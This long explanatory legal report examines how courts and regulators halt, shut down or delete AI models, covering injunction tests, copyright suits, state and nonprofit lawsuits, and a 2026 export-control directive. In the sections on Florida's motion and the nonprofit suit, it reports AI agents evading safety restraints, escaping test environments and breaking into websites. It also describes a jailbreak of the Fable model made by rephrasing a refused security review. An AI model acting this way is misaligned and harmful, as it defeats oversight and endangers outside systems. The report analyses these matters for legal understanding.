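# Court and Government Orders to Halt, Shut Down or Delete AI Models

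## What it means to halt, shut down or delete an AI model

Courts and government agencies sometimes order a company to stop using an AI model, take it off the market or destroy it. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, required the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy any algorithms it had built from data it took unlawfully from Facebook users. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) identifies this as the first order of its kind. Other regulators and private plaintiffs have since sought similar orders, and in June 2026 a US government directive led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two of its models from all users.

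A halt stops a use, a deployment or a training run, and whoever imposed it can lift it later. A shutdown stops all operation of a model but leaves its files intact. Deletion destroys the files. US lawyers often call deletion algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with orders that make a wrongdoer hand over unlawful profits. Strictly, a "kill switch" is the technical ability to shut a model down, which a company may have whether or not anyone orders its use, but commentators also use the term loosely for halts, shutdowns and deletions themselves.

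### The parts of a model

The core of a modern AI model is a long list of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. After training, the weights determine the model's output for a given input. The largest models may have hundreds of billions of weights, and Wilf-Townsend cites estimates that training the most powerful language models costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers guard the weights closely because anyone who obtains them can largely reproduce the model's abilities without paying for training.

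Weights produce outputs only when code loads them and does the arithmetic, a step engineers call inference. There are usually many copies of the weights. During training, developers regularly save the partly trained weights as checkpoints so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. They also keep backups of the finished weights, and a popular product needs the same weights on many servers at once. A late checkpoint may work nearly as well as the final model, so a deletion order that covers only the final file achieves little.

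Customers use a model through a service built around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a text box connected to a model on OpenAI's servers. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) calls a model by itself "an inert artifact" and describes a supply chain that runs from creative works through datasets and training to a base model, then often to fine-tuning (further training on new data) and finally to a deployed product. Different firms may handle different stages, so the firm that a court has power over may not be the one running the model.

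### Why an owner can stop a hosted model but not a downloaded one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of ways to release models, from fully closed models, which no outsider can use, through chatbot apps and programming interfaces (APIs), to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 4, whose weights anyone can download and run. For stopping a model, the important distinction is whether its weights have left the owner's machines.

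When a company serves a model over an API, users have only a connection to it, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The owner can cut that connection, and can do so very quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, linked to every inference job on the company's research machines, that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI built it to stop output even if the control system goes down. The system covers research computing, not the public products, but the owner has the same kind of physical control over both.

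A developer that hosts a model can monitor and limit its use, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). It loses all of these powers over any copy that someone downloads. The new holder can retrain the copy, remove its safety features and pass it on without the developer knowing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore treats open-weight release as irreversible.

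The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) identifies the platforms that distribute model files, and the businesses that build on them, as the main remaining points of control over open-weight models. A court order to take down a developer's download page would slow the spread of new copies but leave existing ones running. The problem also affects strong, current models, since *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that open-weight models catch up with closed systems within a few months.

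### The scale of orders

Suppose a company called Pellworth runs a chatbot on its own servers. It trained the model partly on messages copied without permission from a patients' forum. It is now training a successor. It is also testing a compressed version for phones, and has sold a bank a fine-tuned version that the bank runs on its own machines. The table below applies seven possible orders to Pellworth, roughly from mildest to most severe.

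| Order | What Pellworth must do | What still exists | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict a use | Block medical questions | The model and every other use of it | Yes, almost at once |
| End access | Close the chatbot to customers | The whole model, which staff can still run | Yes, by reopening the service |
| Stop training | Halt work on the successor | The current chatbot and the successor's checkpoints | Yes, from the last checkpoint, with time lost |
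| Shut down | Stop running the model anywhere, including internally | Weights, code, checkpoints and backups | Yes, by restarting it |
| Seize or preserve the weights | Hand them over, or keep them unaltered | The weights, under someone else's control or frozen | Mostly; a copy may have leaked in the meantime |
| Delete the weights | Erase them with all checkpoints and backups | Code, the phone and bank versions, and the training data unless the order covers it | No; Pellworth can only train again |
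| Delete the derivatives | Also erase models made from the original | Code, staff knowledge, past outputs and any copy out of reach | No |

A company can end customers' access to a model without shutting it down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards, and a model withdrawn from the market can still be used in research and internally. If Pellworth only had to close its chatbot, its engineers could go on using the model to write code or to produce training material for its successor. That may be acceptable to a regulator worried about customers, but one worried about the model itself would need a shutdown.

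Pausing a training run is fairly ordinary. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 without a court order. It then adopted rules, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that require monitoring tools to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A court-ordered pause would work the same way mechanically, though a long one could be very expensive because machines would sit idle while competitors kept working.

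Preservation is hard to place on the scale. An order to keep the weights as evidence can apply while the chatbot runs normally, and may cost Pellworth little more than storage. Seizure differs because whoever holds the weights can run the model. Either order may also conflict with deletion, because if Pellworth erases the model early in a lawsuit, it may destroy the best evidence of what went into it.

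A mistaken deletion is permanent. Pellworth could train a replacement on lawful data if it had the money, but the result would not be the same model. An order against Pellworth also does not by itself erase the version on the bank's servers. The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over facial recognition in its stores, addressed a similar problem by requiring the company to instruct others to delete models, which is weaker than being able to make them do so. Writing in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, Margot Kaminski (2025) notes that the instruction had to go to third parties that had received Rite Aid's data and trained models on it.

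The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, set out a scale of measures in an opinion on AI models, EDPB (2024). It starts with a fine or a temporary limit on processing. Next is erasure of the unlawful part of a dataset or, where that is impossible, of the whole dataset, the model or both. When choosing a measure, regulators may consider the gravity of the breach, the risk to individuals, the volume of data, the measure's technical and financial feasibility, and whether retraining would cure the problem.

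### Deleting the training data leaves the model working

If a court ordered Pellworth to erase only the forum messages, the chatbot would answer questions exactly as before. What the model learned from the messages is stored in its weights, and it does not read the original files when it runs. Some chatbots do look up stored documents as they answer, and deleting those documents would change their answers. Wilf-Townsend observes that a model's owner can keep using, copying, licensing or selling it after the training data is gone.

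Deleting a model's training data does not delete the model, which is the practical reason for ordering the model deleted too. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that this is why the FTC ordered the app company Everalbum to delete its face-recognition model along with the photographs it had gathered to build it.

Erasing the dataset may not even remove all of the data. Models sometimes reproduce passages of their training material word for word, so complete or near-complete copies can persist in the weights, as Wilf-Townsend notes. Conversely, if Pellworth deleted the model but kept the messages, it could train another model on them, so an order meant to last has to cover both the model and the messages.

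### Who can issue an order

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A preliminary injunction applies while a case is ongoing, and a permanent one is part of the final judgment. Private parties can ask for either. Perez recounts a long dispute over the copying of LinkedIn profiles, in which the data company hiQ agreed in 2022 to a permanent injunction that required it to stop the copying and destroy the data and its source code.

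A regulator can also go to court, as the FTC did with Rite Aid. Sometimes an agency acts alone, and a judge reviews the order only if someone challenges it afterwards. The Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when it sent Anthropic a directive by letter. The statute determines which route is open, and US statutes differ even where lives are at stake. In Perez's example, a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor must first ask a court. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own emergency order for up to sixty days when a lawsuit is impracticable.

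Many orders to halt, shut down or delete AI models are consent orders, which a company accepts in a settlement. They bind the company but establish little about the law, because no judge has had to decide whether the remedy was justified. When Wilf-Townsend surveyed the FTC's model-deletion orders in 2025, no court had yet addressed the remedy.

A company that disobeys a court order risks being held in contempt, which can bring fines or other sanctions. A court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment options. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and showed buyers a warning screen, and a judge held it in contempt. An appeals court upheld that finding but narrowed the remedy. Perez reports that in June 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to consider whether a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction that does not mention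 its conduct. The answer matters for AI because few orders could list every way of running a model.

How often do public authorities actually stop AI systems? Perez had two language models from rival companies classify reports in a public database of AI incidents. Of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, 972 involved no stop at all. The other 241 break down as follows:

- 76 private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing its product
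- 58 orders by agencies or other executive bodies
- 41 court orders
- 34 cut-offs by platforms or infrastructure providers
- 32 automatic technical stops

These numbers are rough, since the two models initially agreed on the type of stop in about 80% of cases and the database includes cars and aircraft software as well as chatbots. Still, agencies and courts together account for 99 of the 241 stops, more than the companies' own decisions do, and agencies acted more often than courts.

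### Three grounds for an order

An authority may object to how a model was made. Pellworth copied the forum messages unlawfully, and that is a ground for action even if the chatbot has never harmed anyone. The FTC's usual wording covers any model that originated "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data. The EDPB, however, says that unlawful training should not affect a model's later operation if the developer can show that running the model involves no personal data.

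A complaint can also be about what a model has done. If Pellworth's chatbot gave patients dangerous advice, it would not matter whether every training document was licensed. In a Jotwell review, Kaminski credits the legal scholar Christina Lee with distinguishing this kind of complaint from the previous one. Lee argues that regulators have used "disgorgement" for two remedies, one aimed at tainted data and the other closer to a product recall. A recall requires a pattern of hazardous defects but no proof of wrongdoing, and it can begin with a warning label or a minor repair. For Pellworth, that might mean blocking medical questions until it fixed the model.

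Orders based on what a model might do are the hardest to justify. The June 2026 directive was one of these, because the government was concerned that Anthropic's models could help attackers. Waiting for proof may mean waiting until the disaster happens, but courts can be wary of acting without it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez recounts that a federal judge blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect. An agency that wants to stop a whole class of AI models could face the same objection. A prediction of harm is also a much better reason for a halt than for deletion, because the authority can lift a halt if the prediction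 turns out to be wrong.

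## Injunctions against using or developing a model

A plaintiff who wants a US court to stop a company from using or developing an AI model must ask for an injunction, which judges regard as an exceptional remedy. Most successful lawsuits end in an award of money. To get an injunction, the plaintiff must pass one test while the case is under way and a slightly different one after winning it.

### The tests for an injunction

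Federal courts take the test for a preliminary injunction from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 Supreme Court decision. Environmental groups had won restrictions on the Navy's sonar training off southern California because sonar can injure whales and dolphins. The Navy appealed, and the Supreme Court sided with it. A plaintiff, the Court held, must show that:

1. they will probably win the case;
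2. without an order now, they will probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment cannot repair;
3. the balance of hardships between the two sides favors them;
4. an injunction is in the public interest.

The lower courts had accepted a possibility of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court required a likelihood. Even a likely injury to the animals would not have been enough, the Court said, because the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed it. Under that reasoning, someone who sues over a feared AI disaster must show that the disaster is likely, and even then the developer can answer that national security depends on its work continuing.

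Some courts apply the factors more strictly than others. The federal appeals court that covers California, where most of the leading US developers have their headquarters, will accept "serious questions" about the merits in place of probable success if denying the injunction would harm the plaintiff much more than granting it would harm the defendant. State courts have their own versions of the test.

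A plaintiff who cannot wait a few weeks can ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge may grant before the other side has responded. The Vermont Judiciary has posted an order in a case where a man sought to block software updates that he claimed would destroy four AI "entities" he regarded as autonomous presences. Under Vermont's rule, he had to swear in an affidavit to specific facts that clearly showed immediate and irreparable injury.

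A court considers a permanent injunction after the plaintiff has won, so it no longer weighs the plaintiff's likelihood of success. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the plaintiff must still show that it suffered an irreparable injury, that money cannot make up for that injury, that the balance of hardships favors an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. In that case, a jury had found that eBay infringed a small company's patents, and the Supreme Court rejected the patent appeals court's general rule that winning patent owners get an injunction. Courts now apply the same test in copyright cases.

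Justice Anthony Kennedy's separate opinion in *eBay* may matter as much for AI as the test itself. He wrote that damages may be enough when the patented invention is a small part of a product and the owner mainly wants leverage for a bigger payment. A large AI model is an extreme case of a product with many small parts, since one newspaper's archive is a tiny share of its training data.

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also requires an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without sending the reader to another document. A company that disobeys can be held in contempt, so it has to know what would count as disobedience. An order to "develop AI safely" would be too vague, but a narrow request can easily meet the rule. In April 2026, for example, a woman suing OpenAI in San Francisco filed *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining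 Order* (2026), which asked the court to make OpenAI cut off one named ChatGPT user.

Rule 65 also normally requires a plaintiff who gets a preliminary injunction to put up security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. For a halt to a large training run, a judge could set a sum that no charity or small publisher could pay, which could prevent some AI cases from being brought.

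### Applying the factors to a model

Suppose the patients' forum whose messages Pellworth copied now sues, together with some of the patients, and asks for a preliminary injunction against the chatbot.

Whether the harm is irreparable depends on what the plaintiffs stand to lose. If the chatbot sometimes repeats a patient's messages word for word, there is a good argument for irreparable harm, because each disclosure is permanent and no payment restores the patient's privacy. If the forum complains that Pellworth never paid for a license, the loss is money, which a court can award at the end of the case. In either case, the plaintiffs must also show that running the chatbot or training its successor does them new harm, because an injunction only applies to future conduct, and the copying and original training are in the past.

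Nobody can say precisely what the forum's messages contributed to the model, which helps both sides on whether money would be adequate. Judges are more willing to issue an injunction when they cannot calculate damages, which favors the plaintiffs. But Pellworth can cite Kennedy's point to argue that the owner of such a small part of the product should get a fee and no power to stop the whole product.

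The hardship to Pellworth depends on the order. A filter that stops the chatbot from repeating forum messages would cause little hardship, but halting the successor's training for the length of a lawsuit could cause far more. Courts give little weight to profits that a defendant made by breaking the law, but before judgment nobody has established that Pellworth broke it.

The public interest includes people outside the lawsuit. Pellworth's customers would lose a service they rely on. But patients may stop talking to each other online if any company can copy what they write. A judge could reasonably grant or deny a full shutdown. The filter is much easier to justify, and the plaintiffs would do well to ask for it first.

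### Song lyrics and news articles

In *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, filed in 2023, music publishers accused Anthropic of copying song lyrics to train its Claude models. They asked for a preliminary injunction that would make Anthropic stop Claude from reproducing their lyrics and bar the company from training future models on them. On the first request, Anthropic agreed to keep its existing filters and apply them to future models, and Judge Eumi Lee approved the agreement in January 2025. She denied the second request in March 2025.

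One reason was that the scope of the request was unclear. The complaint listed 500 songs, but the publishers wanted an order covering their entire catalogs, potentially hundreds of thousands of works. Anthropic would have had no reliable way to tell which lyrics it had to keep out of its training data.

Lee also found no proof of irreparable harm. The publishers argued that unlicensed training damaged their reputation and undercut the market for licensing lyrics to AI companies. She was not persuaded that training itself, as opposed to Claude's output, had hurt their reputation, and damages can replace lost license fees. The publishers were in effect asking her to define a licensing market before any court had settled whether AI developers need a license, a question she left open.

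In October 2025 Lee declined to dismiss the publishers' claims that Anthropic was also responsible for infringement by Claude's users. Although she refused a preliminary injunction, the court could still grant a permanent one if the publishers win. Copyright law separately allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies.

The Delhi High Court refused a similar request in July 2026, for different reasons. The news agency ANI had sought an interim injunction against OpenAI for training on its articles. Indian courts consider whether the plaintiff appears to have a case, which side would suffer more if the order were granted or refused, and whether the harm is irreparable. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that Justice Amit Bansal addressed the question Lee had avoided. He provisionally found that, on the facts of ANI's case,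 OpenAI's training did not infringe because it fell within an exception in Indian copyright law.

That alone would have justified refusing the injunction, but Bansal also relied heavily on the public interest. He wrote that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it needed licenses from many sources. In his view, an injunction would hold back AI, especially models under development in India, and would hurt millions of Indian ChatGPT users, many of whom pay nothing.

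The point about users is fair, and a US judge could adopt it under the fourth *Winter* factor. The point about licenses is weaker. A government-led committee had already proposed a blanket license that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed and pay royalties set by statute, without negotiating with each source. Thyagarajan also notes that the ruling does not mean licenses can never be required.

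### Florida's motion against OpenAI

The music publishers and ANI wanted Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively, to stop using particular works. Since the summer of 2026, other plaintiffs have asked courts to stop the development of new models.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. His office's *Complaint* (2026) deals mostly with harm to ChatGPT's users, including suicide, violence and addiction among teenagers. The claims include deceptive and unfair practices under Florida's consumer protection statute, negligence, defective design and public nuisance, which Florida defines as annoyance to the community or harm to public health. In the defective design claim, the state argues that OpenAI and Altman released ChatGPT although, by their own account, it could lead to human extinction, and that such dangers outweigh any benefits.

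The state asked for damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 per willful violation, and a permanent injunction against the practices it had described. It wanted the injunction to stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks. It did not expressly ask the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models.

The case was then in federal court over the summer. OpenAI moved it there because the complaint referred to a federal children's privacy law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida replied that it was suing only under state law. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

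On September 28, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County circuit court for a temporary injunction, Florida's name for a preliminary one. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, and Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describe what he wants the court to do:

- bar OpenAI and Altman from developing new AI models without independent, third-party safety guardrails
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT
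- stop OpenAI from collecting the data of children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
- stop it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
- restrict ChatGPT's human-like manner, including first-person language, and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged

To support the first request, the state cites incidents in which OpenAI's models got around safety restraints. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) lists a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, attempts on US government websites and unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. The state also relies on Axios's report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are looking into tens of thousands of incidents. Most of those examined so far have caused no known real-world harm, which weakens them as proof of irreparable injury.

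The state also cites OpenAI's own statements in favor of slowing down. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state's lawyers wrote. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company wants policies for the entire AI industry, "not just one company". Being willing to slow down if every competitor does is different from agreeing to slow down alone.

Pusateri also pointed out that OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models. That pause ended on October 1, three days after Florida filed its motion. In any case, a defendant generally cannot defeat a request for an injunction by stopping voluntarily, unless the conduct clearly will not resume. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

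Florida has a big advantage over a private plaintiff because its appeals courts have presumed irreparable harm when a government seeks an injunction to enforce its public health and safety laws. Florida's consumer statute also lets the state sue someone who is "likely to violate" it, without waiting for a violation.

The state still has to show that developing a model breaks Florida law. The statute covers "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something. On an ordinary reading, training an unreleased model is none of these. The nuisance claim has no such limit, but the state asks the court to declare that the marketing, promotion, sale and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida are a nuisance. That declaration would not obviously cover a training run in another state. The requests about children and advertising fit the complaint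 much better, and a judge could grant them while refusing the request about development.

### The suits by other states and by nonprofits

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Claims Journal reports that the states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

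The broadest request came on November 12, when four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. According to Claims Journal, they want the court to bar the five companies from further developing systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Florida, by contrast, would let OpenAI continue its work with outside guardrails.

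The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A private plaintiff cannot get damages under it but can get an injunction, including against someone who only "proposes" to engage in such a practice. A practice can be unlawful under this statute because it violates another law, and the nonprofits argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance. They point to models that escaped test environments and attacked government websites, and to warnings by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk that AI could destroy civilization. When Claims Journal published its report the next day, Meta had declined to comment and the other companies had not responded.

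### Can a court enjoin a catastrophe that has not happened?

Setting aside the claims about children and advertising, the argument for stopping development needs five premises:

1. The plaintiff has standing, meaning a right to bring this particular complaint to court.
2. Developing the model is a wrong under existing law.
3. The catastrophe is probable enough to justify an order.
4. The defendant's work would help cause it, and stopping that work would reduce the danger.
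5. A judge can write an order that the company can follow and the court can enforce.

Federal courts require a concrete and imminent injury to the plaintiff, so standing is a problem for anyone suing to prevent an AI catastrophe, an interest everyone shares. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected a suit over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that the plaintiff feared would destroy the Earth. The judges held that a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury. State standing rules are looser. Florida's attorney general can sue under the consumer statute without having been injured. California requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, but its Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can qualify by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as the time did not go into the lawsuit itself. The nonprofits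 could well qualify this way in a California court but would have a harder time in a federal one.

Finding a legal wrong is harder. Congress has not banned the training of powerful models, so the plaintiffs depend on broad laws about nuisance and unfair practices. Developers can object that a judge who stretched those laws to cover AI research would be making policy that legislators have declined to make, and they may also raise free-speech objections. California courts sometimes refuse injunctions under the Unfair Competition Law when an order would draw them into complex economic policy. The plaintiffs can reply that judges have long applied nuisance law to new dangers. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was poisonous. But that paint was already in homes. The closest AI incidents are the break-ins, because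 a company whose agent hacks a government website has affected outsiders even if it never releases the model.

How probable must the catastrophe be? An advocate of an injunction could start from a formula that Judge Richard Posner proposed in 1986. A court should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × H(plaintiff) > (1 − P) × H(defendant)

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, H(plaintiff) is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and H(defendant) is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Suppose the nonprofits have a 20% chance of winning and a halt would cost the developers $50 billion. The order passes if the expected harm without it is more than $200 billion. If a global catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, a halt that lowered its probability by slightly more than 0.2 percentage points would be worth it.

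But this arithmetic would justify an injunction against any activity that might cause a large enough disaster, and it could have stopped the collider. *Winter* rules it out by requiring irreparable harm to be likely, however large. The plaintiffs' best reply is that courts have sometimes acted on less. In the 1970s the Reserve Mining Company was dumping waste containing asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, a source of drinking water. A federal appeals court found a health risk but no proof that harm was probable. It refused to close the plant immediately but required the company to end the discharge within a reasonable time. However, the court was applying a pollution statute that covered discharges "endangering" health, and the AI plaintiffs have no equivalent statute.

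The executives' warnings are most useful here. The collider's physicists had studied the danger and concluded that there was none, whereas leading AI developers have publicly described a danger from their own industry. A court can admit a company's statements as evidence against it, and they help to show that the company knew of the risk. They are much weaker evidence of how large the risk is, because a warning that AI could destroy civilization does not show that a particular company's next model probably will.

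Each developer can contest causation by arguing that its rivals would build the same systems anyway, some of them in countries where a US court has no power. The nonprofits partly meet this objection by suing five companies at once. They can also cite *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a 2007 climate case in which the Supreme Court accepted that an order can be worthwhile even if it reduces a danger without eliminating it. But if halting US companies let less careful developers abroad take the lead, the order might not reduce the danger. The plaintiffs would need evidence on that point, and the developers would bring their own.

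The order itself would also be hard to word clearly. Florida's phrase "independent safety guardrails" does not specify who counts as independent or what a guardrail has to achieve. It is also unclear whether a routine update to ChatGPT would count as a new model. The eight states' condition is worse because there is no agreed test for whether a model is aligned with human values, so OpenAI could never be sure that it had complied. A judge could write a clearer order by naming an evaluator, listing the tests a model must pass, and limiting the computing power of any training run until the model passes them. The judge would still have to choose the tests and the limit without a statute as a guide.

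A narrower order would avoid most of these difficulties. Florida could ask the court to forbid OpenAI from testing agents on machines connected to the internet. The state could point to past break-ins, and the company would know exactly what it had to do.

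## Government orders to withdraw a model

A government agency can sometimes stop a model much faster than a court, because it does not have to wait for a plaintiff or hold a hearing first. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two models off the market worldwide within hours.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of partners that defend networks and infrastructure. Anthropic sold Fable to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

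At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a license to give any foreign national access to either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

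The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its older models remained available. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export controls to block Fable altogether. That is plausible, since an official told Axios that the administration had already tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

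On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable stayed off the market, although it had the stronger safeguards. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

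### The disputed evidence

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. In his account, as reported by Rozenshtein, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and turned to export controls only when Anthropic refused.

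Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws. According to CEPA, a policy institute, the company also said it had only 90 minutes to comply and that nobody had genuinely asked for its cooperation.

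Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing Amazon's findings with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify a number of vulnerabilities and to write code that showed how to exploit one of them. It also reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

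These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples did not depend on anything unique to Fable. They don't show what else an attacker could have obtained with the same trick, and Anthropic is not a neutral party. The government could have responded with its own results, but Lutnick gave no technical findings when he imposed or loosened the order.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to another Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see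 how CAISI's work supported an emergency order.

Anthropic also showed the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, a well-known security expert, who concluded that the export controls "harm US cybersecurity". According to CEPA's account of the experiment, Fable refused to review some flawed code for security problems, so the researchers asked it to "fix this code". Defenders do this kind of work every day, but a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the result may be harmful even if the prompt sounds innocent.

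The jailbreak of Fable does not explain why the order also covered Mythos. The jailbreak matters because it might give ordinary users abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted Mythos users, but Amazon's report gave no new reason to cut off those vetted users. One possible explanation is that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that this claim comes from a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised it.

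The factual dispute reflects a disagreement about when a model is dangerous enough to control. Hoefer describes two approaches. A government can ask whether the model lets an adversary do something that other available tools don't, or it can act whenever a model has a sensitive capability, even if other tools have it too. Anthropic's defense works only under the first approach.

The first approach makes more sense for an order against one product, because removing Fable achieves little if an attacker can get the same help from GPT-5.5. The second is easier to administer, since officials don't have to track what every other model can do. It also has an advantage when a capability is new, because nobody can withdraw the capability once it has spread.

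### Is using a model an export?

The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under it cover software and "technology" as well as physical goods. "Technology" roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in Ohio who gives controlled blueprints to a Canadian colleague there is treated as having exported them to Canada.

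BIS usually publishes lists of what needs a license. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular item or transaction. The letter takes effect at once, with no public rulemaking. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler said the letters do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

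Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter to Anthropic. BIS may require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The 2018 act also authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

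The military-intelligence rule is a poor match for an order that applied to every foreign national. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for a restriction this broad. The emerging-technology provision raises the separate question of whether Lutnick followed its interagency and public notice process. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked him this in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

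Even if one of these provisions applies, the government has to identify an export. Rozenshtein considers whether the weights, the model's outputs or access to the running model could count as one.

The weights fit best, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. A control on weights would affect only foreign employees who handle them, some of whom might be best placed to fix a security problem.

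A model's output could also be an export. If Fable gave a foreign user instructions for building a hacking tool that is already under export control, those instructions might count as technology, and Anthropic would clearly have released them. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, without singling out any type of answer or naming the controlled items that the answers might help someone build.

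The letter restricted access to Fable. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in a 2016 rule BIS did not treat merely potential access to technology as a "release", because such access reveals nothing about the technology. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the architecture or the code.

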